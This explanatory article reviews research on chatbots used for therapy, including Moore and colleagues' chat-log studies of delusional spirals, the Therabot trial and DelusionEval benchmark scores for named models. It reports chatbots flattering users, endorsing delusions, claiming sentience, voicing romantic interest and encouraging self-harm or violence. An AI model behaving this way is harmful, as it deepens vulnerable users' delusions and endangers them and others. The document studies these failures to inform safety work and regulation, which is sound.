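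Models can look much better on routine work. *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* reports that LLMs performed strongly on single replies compared with eight therapists in training. Trainees writing short answers on paper are an easy group to beat. The result doesn't conflict with Moore's, because a model that is good at encouraging a depressed client to plan an activity may still be bad at telling another client that they are not dead.

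All of the models in Moore's study are now old, so their scores from April 2025 aren't a reliable description of current chatbots. Moore told The Thinking Mind Podcast that GPT-5 had responded better than its predecessor to the test messages, but he gave no figures. He said this only months after the study had concluded that "scaling as usual" might not fix the problem.

### Can a chatbot replace a therapist?

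Moore and colleagues, who do not base their case on the scores, divide the obstacles into practical ones, which a better model might overcome, and foundational ones, which it might not.

The most important practical obstacle is sycophancy. Therapy requires confrontation as well as support, because a person with a delusion or an obsession may have little insight into it. A model trained to please its users has learned to agree with them instead. OpenAI had acknowledged that sycophancy can raise safety concerns around mental health. *Public Health Risk Management, Policy, and Ethical Imperatives* describes another test, in which ten therapy or companion chatbots were presented with fictional teenagers who proposed harmful plans, such as dropping out of school. The chatbots endorsed the plans in 19 of 60 cases. Moore and colleagues also mention privacy, since a model trained on therapy sessions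 may repeat parts of them, and skills that nobody has tested, such as building an understanding of how a client thinks. These are strong reasons not to deploy a chatbot as a therapist now, but they do not show that a chatbot could never become one.

The foundational argument is that therapy works through a relationship between people, and that a therapeutic alliance requires someone with an identity and a stake in the relationship. An LLM has neither, so it can't form an alliance, however good its replies become. Clients also use therapy to practise being in a human relationship, including its discomfort. Moore doubted that a relationship with an AI system serves "the same end goal of mending human relationships" (Wells).

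Whether this argument works depends on what an alliance is. Researchers usually measure it by asking clients about trust and collaboration. By that measure, chatbots can already form one, as the Therabot trial described below found. If an alliance requires a person by definition, a chatbot cannot have one, but the argument still lacks evidence that clients get better because of the person and not because of the trust they feel. The guidelines show that the alliance matters, but they were written about human therapists, so they could not show which part of it helps clients.

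Clients' ratings are not decisive either. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a randomised trial of the chatbot Woebot, people reported similar levels of bond with a generative version and with the standard one, which uses scripted replies. This suggests the ratings may measure much less than what Moore means by a relationship.

Moore's most persuasive version of the argument concerns shame. People often say they prefer a chatbot because they feel no shame in front of it. Moore accepted this on The Thinking Mind Podcast but suggested that working through shame with another person may be part of recovery. The interviewer, psychiatrist Alex Curmi, agreed from clinical experience and thought the same of social anxiety. Moore also called this idea "somewhat of an empirical claim", which seems right. The idea is plausible for someone whose problems are with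 other people, but much less so for someone who wants help with a phobia of spiders.

The remaining foundational obstacles are physical and legal. A chatbot can't visit a client's home or remove dangerous objects from it, and nobody has settled what it should do when a client threatens to harm someone. Software alone therefore can't do everything the guidelines call for, but neither can a human therapist who works by text message, and Moore and colleagues accept that such therapy helps people. The foundational argument succeeds as a case against replacing the whole profession, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could never treat some clients well.

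### The Therabot trial and access to care

The best evidence in favor of therapy chatbots appeared a month before Moore's study. Researchers at Dartmouth College had spent years building Therabot, a chatbot trained on model therapy dialogues written by experts. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that they enrolled 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating, gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by 2.63 in the waiting group. Users spent a total of about six hours with the chatbot and rated their alliance with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist.

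Therabot helped its users, but less than the publicity implied. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average 51% reduction in symptoms of depression and compares the results to those of outpatient therapy. But people on the waiting list also improved, by more than two fifths as much as the Therabot users, and no group in the trial saw a therapist.

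Moore raised the second point in an August 2025 radio interview, WNYC's *The Future of Using AI for Therapy*, and has called for trials that compare chatbots with another active treatment. Moore also said that a clinician had screened every message in the trial. Dartmouth describes looser supervision, in which researchers reviewed conversations and were ready to step in, and the app had a button for reaching a crisis line. By either account, the trial did not test a chatbot working alone. The two teams agree on the question that Moore's study asked. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

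They differ more over people who have no therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, said the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A waiting list is the right comparison for these people, because they would otherwise wait, and Therabot did better than that. Moore and colleagues reply that the shortage is a failure of the health system, which LLMs can't fix, and that therapy is risky enough to require a precautionary approach. The first reply is true but of little use to someone who needs help this month. The second is a good argument against the chatbots that people actually use, which lack Therabot's training and staff.

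Supervision might make chatbots somewhat safer while keeping the benefit. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a small pilot in which 8% of participants set off an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none required contacting the user. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports a pilot in which therapists could monitor a CBT chatbot's exchanges, and no alerts arose. Neither pilot was large enough to reveal rare disasters. Supervision also takes time from clinicians, who are in short supply, though far less than weekly sessions would.

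### Supporting therapists instead

Moore and colleagues would rather see LLMs assist with care. A model can play a patient so that trainees can practise without risk to anyone. It can also help people sign up for insurance, claim back the cost of sessions or find a therapist with free appointments. These tasks address some of the reasons people go without therapy, and a mistake in an insurance claim is easier to correct than one made in a crisis. In Wells, Nick Haber, the study's senior author, suggested that patients could also use LLMs for journaling, reflection and coaching.

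Support roles that involve treatment still need testing. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, a pilot study of internet-based CBT, concluded that LLMs could be useful to therapists, but it rated the quality of replies, not their clinical safety. Haber's examples also show that the line between support and therapy is blurred. A person journaling with a chatbot about a bad day may mention that they no longer want to live, and the chatbot then needs the skills that Moore's study tested.

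In interviews, Moore has focused more on how much control users give chatbots. Moore told WNYC that the worry is "when we put the chatbot in the driver's seat". Asking a chatbot whether to leave a marriage gives it a lot of power, while asking it to rephrase a troubling thought gives it little, because the user can judge the result. Moore suggested that users test a chatbot by proposing an idea they know is bad and seeing whether it agrees.

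One caller to the programme, a trainee counsellor with bipolar disorder, used chatbots between sessions because insurance would not pay for weekly therapy. The caller made specific requests, checked the answers against years of study and found the chatbots very helpful. This is close to the use Moore considers reasonable, but it depends on knowledge most users lack. A second caller, a psychiatrist, thought chatbots might manage counselling but not the slower work of changing a personality. Such reports show that some people benefit, but not how many are harmed, because people whose delusions are supported by a chatbot are unlikely to call in and complain about it.

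Moore told The Thinking Mind Podcast that people building AI therapy "have the same ends" and that the disagreement is about means. Moore also complained of being unable to find out how many people take such problems to ChatGPT or what those conversations look like. By then the team had begun collecting chat logs from people who had become delusional while talking to chatbots.

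## Real conversations, model tests and policy advice, 2025 to 2026

The 2025 therapy study used messages from imaginary clients to test how a chatbot answers someone who is already deluded. It could not show how a person and a chatbot reach that point over weeks of conversation. To study this, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 real messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot build up the user's false beliefs together.

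The researchers found these people through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people whom chatbots have emotionally harmed. One user came to believe that they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play one of the characters and fell in love with it. A third, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

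The team left out logs that showed no sign of delusions and had no logs from ordinary users for comparison, so the study cannot show how common spirals are. Where the logs identified the chatbot, 81% of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o. One user supplied 31% of all the messages.

### What the transcripts contain

After reading samples, the researchers wrote 28 codes, each a label for one kind of behaviour in a single message, such as "chatbot endorses a delusion". There were too many messages to label by hand, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the LLM judge. It read each message along with the three before it and scored how well a code fitted on a scale from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

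To check the judge, Moore and colleagues labelled 560 messages themselves. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the human majority was 0.566, and the humans' agreement with one another was 0.613. The judge did almost as well as a person, but the human labellers also often disagreed about these codes.

The judge's mistakes were also mostly false matches. In the half of the check that used random messages, the judge found a match in 49 of 280 cases, while the human majority found a match in only 25 of them. The published rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, though this varies by code. People confirmed 13 of the 14 messages that the judge had flagged as claims of sentience, but only 4 of the 13 it had flagged for telling users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

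The judge found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. (The preprint's introduction gives a figure above 80%, but its chart and the researchers' later summary both give 70%.) This figure is hard to interpret without logs of ordinary conversations to compare it with, because the sycophancy codes include restating what the user said, which a chatbot may also do when helping someone plan a holiday. The findings on sentience are more informative. Chatbots claimed or implied feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages, and every user at some point treated the chatbot as sentient.

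Romantic messages and claims of sentience tended to appear together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. The preprint puts the number of users who expressed romantic interest at 19 in one passage and 15 in another. The later summary gives 15, which is also the number of users who sent at least five such messages.

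Conversations also lasted longer after these messages. Moore and colleagues estimated that the rest of a conversation was more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, and more than 50% longer after a chatbot's claim of sentience, than after other messages at the same relative point. They suspect that such messages keep people talking. That is plausible, but the estimate adjusts only for the message's position. Lonely users who would have talked for hours anyway may also be more likely to bring up love, which would produce the same pattern.

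The chatbots' replies to people in crisis are the most alarming result, but also one of the least precise. Two researchers read every user message that the judge had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. Soon after the suicidal messages, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases.

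After the violent messages, chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. The preprint gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 33.3% in one place and 17% in another. The researchers' summary of the published paper gives 33.3%, so the 17% is probably the rate of discouragement, reported by mistake.

But the researchers did not check all the chatbots' replies as they had checked the users' messages. In the validation sample, people confirmed only three of the ten replies that the judge had flagged as facilitating self-harm, and three of the ten flagged for violence. The cases also came from few people, since only three users sent five or more suicidal messages and only two sent five or more violent ones. The study's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots facilitate self-harm or violence, but some of the failures are beyond doubt. When one user threatened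 to kill employees of an AI company for destroying his AI girlfriend, the chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then take revenge with her beside him.

Moore co-wrote *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with nine people about their experiences of such spirals.

### Who influences whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 19 people's logs to estimate how well the person's and the chatbot's delusional messages each predict what comes next. Counting messages can't show whether a chatbot strengthens a delusion or repeats one that would have grown anyway. People have long included radio and television in their delusions, and the broadcasts didn't necessarily cause them.

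Their statistical model has four paths of influence: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to its own later messages. For a user's message, it has roughly this form:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂

Here a is the user's baseline, z₁ is the influence left over from the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is the influence left over from the user's own. The b values set the strength of each path. Every new delusional message raises the corresponding z, which then decays by a fixed proportion with each turn. If delusional messages arrive faster than their influence fades, it builds up. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages.

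| Path | Strength (b) | Half-life, in turns | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users sway chatbots strongly but briefly. With these figures, the effect of a user's message on the chatbot falls from 5.68 to about 0.06 after three turns of decay. A chatbot's message has a weaker effect on the user, but about 0.09 of it remains after three turns, as does more than 0.5 of the chatbot's effect on itself. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's effect on itself was the largest, averaging 1.09, which roughly triples the odds that its next message endorses a delusion. That fits how LLMs work, since a chatbot's earlier replies are part of the text it continues.

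When Mehta and colleagues removed the path from chatbot to user, their statistical model fitted the logs significantly worse. The chatbot's earlier messages therefore helped predict whether the user's next message would be delusional, even after accounting for everything the user had said before. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot's messages caused the user's delusional ones. A user's worsening illness could first draw a delusional reply from the chatbot and only later show in the user's own messages.

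The labels may add to the problem, because the LLM judge saw the three preceding messages when it labelled each message. A delusional reply from the chatbot could therefore have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. The analysis doesn't account for labelling errors. An experiment could settle the question, but it would mean trying to make people deluded. The results make it harder to believe that chatbots only echo their users, but they don't show how many of these people would have become deluded without a chatbot.

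### Newer models in old conversations

If chatbots tend to keep up their own delusional content, a good test of a new model is whether it recovers when put into a conversation that has already gone wrong. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *DelusionEval*, released in August. They took 589 stretches of conversation, most of about 20 messages, from the logs of 18 users. At each user message, the tested model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote a reply, which GPT-5.1 judged against 16 of the chatbot codes. The conversation then continued with the original chatbot's reply instead of the tested model's.

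This keeps the test the same for every model, but no model can steer the conversation back to reality, because the user never sees its replies. The test measures how a model responds in the middle of a spiral but can't show whether the model would have let one develop.

Every model did better than the original transcripts on delusions, sycophancy, relationship talk and facilitating harm. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers had picked these stretches because the original chatbot behaved badly in them, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, and when the researchers ran it again, its rate for the delusional codes was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the transcripts. The rerun is the fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4's 15.6% is still a large improvement on it.

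The individual codes are more informative than the averages. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in only 1.2% of its replies, but it brought in themes such as awakening or AI consciousness in 41.1%, which accounts for most of its 15.6% average. The table gives the share of replies that matched each of four codes. A high figure is good only in the last column.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
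|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
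| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

Neither newer nor larger models were reliably safer. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on delusions, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Haiku. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, both released in March 2026, are at opposite ends of the table, so a developer's choices seem to matter more than the release date. The small Qwen model rarely endorsed a delusion but also hardly ever discouraged self-harm, so a single safety score would not show its main fault.

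More reasoning before the answer lowered GPT-5.4's delusional rate by only 2.6 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. In its written reasoning, a larger Qwen model often treated the conversation as fiction or roleplay and so classed its replies as following the safety rules, which may explain why more reasoning made little difference.

When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the history, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of the rise may come from a change in the sample, since only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add. The self-harm histories also came from only six users. The score covers every reply in a stretch, so a model loses points if it discourages self-harm once and then answers a later message about something else. Even so, the increase is a concern because safety tests with short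 prompts would miss it.

The test may also make chatbots look safer than they are in daily use, because it leaves out the memory features that carry information from one conversation to the next. The newest models tested are those in the table, so the results don't cover the GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 generations that have since replaced them.

OpenAI gave a gift and computing credits for the chat-log study and a grant for DelusionEval, and Google gave computing credits for both. Neither company's older models did well, and nothing in the results suggests that the funding influenced them. The choice of judge is a more practical concern. An OpenAI model graded the replies and OpenAI's newest models did best, so the scoring should be repeated with another company's model. However, GPT-4o's poor results suggest that the judge did not simply favour OpenAI's models.

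### Advice to regulators

Moore's group has taken its findings to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, two of Moore's frequent co-authors, presented the slides *Evaluating Use of Large Language Models for Therapy* for the agency's November 2025 meeting on AI and mental health. The slides draw on the 2025 therapy study, but Moore did not write them. That December, Moore co-wrote the group's comment to the agency, Stanford HAI's *Response to FDA's Request for Comment on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Moore also co-wrote a one-page brief for state and federal policymakers, *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*.

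The comment and the brief make much the same recommendations. Independent evaluators should test chatbots that people use for mental health, and companies should report their own test results and safety procedures. Outside auditors should have access to the models. Regulators should separate products meant for therapy from general chatbots. The brief adds that chatbots should make clear that they are not sentient and should not form romantic or platonic relationships with users. In the chat-log study, Moore and colleagues also ask companies to share anonymised data on harm, including borderline cases.

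The requests for data and access have the strongest support. According to the brief, 24% of American adults in a representative survey had used LLMs for mental health, and OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week show suicidal intent in conversations with its chatbots. The companies hold those conversations, while Moore's team had to find 19 people through a support group and the press. Auditors also need repeated access to the versions that people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's website with the interface that developers use, and found that the same developer version reversed its behaviour within two months.

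California has adopted part of this. According to Agnew and Ong, the state's SB 243 requires chatbot operators to have procedures for responding to suicidal users and to report statistics on them. That is much less than giving researchers data on delusions or auditors access to models.

Privacy is a serious objection to sharing more data. Moore and colleagues kept most of the DelusionEval histories to 20 messages partly because they could not reliably remove identifying details from longer ones, yet the danger seems greatest in long conversations. Stanford University's licence for the data forbids using it for law-enforcement profiling. Companies could share the codes without the text, as Mehta and colleagues plan to do with their own data. This would protect users better, but outsiders could not check whether the codes were right.

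Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats and step in, since phone numbers for crisis lines had not been enough for several of their users. But 51 of the 133 messages that their judge flagged as violent were false alarms, and those messages came from people in severe distress. Real threats are much rarer among ordinary users. If 100 of a million messages contained one and a tool wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the rest, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Mehta and colleagues warn that automatic labels could stigmatise people or get their accounts restricted, and that religious statements are especially easy to misread. They consider their own method unfit for screening or enforcement. Human review would catch many mistakes, but it would require strangers to read private conversations.

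Separate designations for therapy products would be easier to write into law than to apply. The FDA already distinguishes software that is not a medical device, low-risk functions that it chooses not to regulate, and mental health devices that it must review before sale, but people don't follow these categories. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* argues that LLMs regularly work as mental health tools whatever their makers intended. A strict rule for therapy apps could therefore fail to cover the general chatbots in Moore's transcripts. The recommendation makes sense only together with duties for general chatbots, which the brief also proposes.

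Federal rules have not caught up with either kind of product. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper contains 26 questions and is not even draft guidance. Moore co-wrote a Stanford response to it in October. Around the time of the 2025 meeting, Lenz reported that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of them for mental health.

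Some of the proposed limits on what chatbots may say about themselves are better than others. Requiring a general chatbot to say that it is not sentient takes little away from users, and people can recognise a claim of sentience fairly reliably. A ban on romance would take away more, because some adults want romantic fiction or roleplay. Moore and colleagues reply that one of the users they studied began by writing fiction and ended up believing that a character was real. That is a reason for chatbots to step out of a story when a user seems to believe it, but it hardly justifies banning the story. The rule against platonic relationships is too vague to enforce. When the researchers labelled chatbot messages for platonic affinity, their agreement was barely better than chance.

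Strict rules could also leave some people who cannot get a therapist with nobody to talk to, if companies respond by having their chatbots refuse to discuss distress at all. The brief proposes milder rules, which would let people keep using chatbots for support but require the chatbots to stop flattering them, disclose that they are AI and connect them effectively with help in a crisis. Illinois has gone further by passing a law that prohibits AI therapy.
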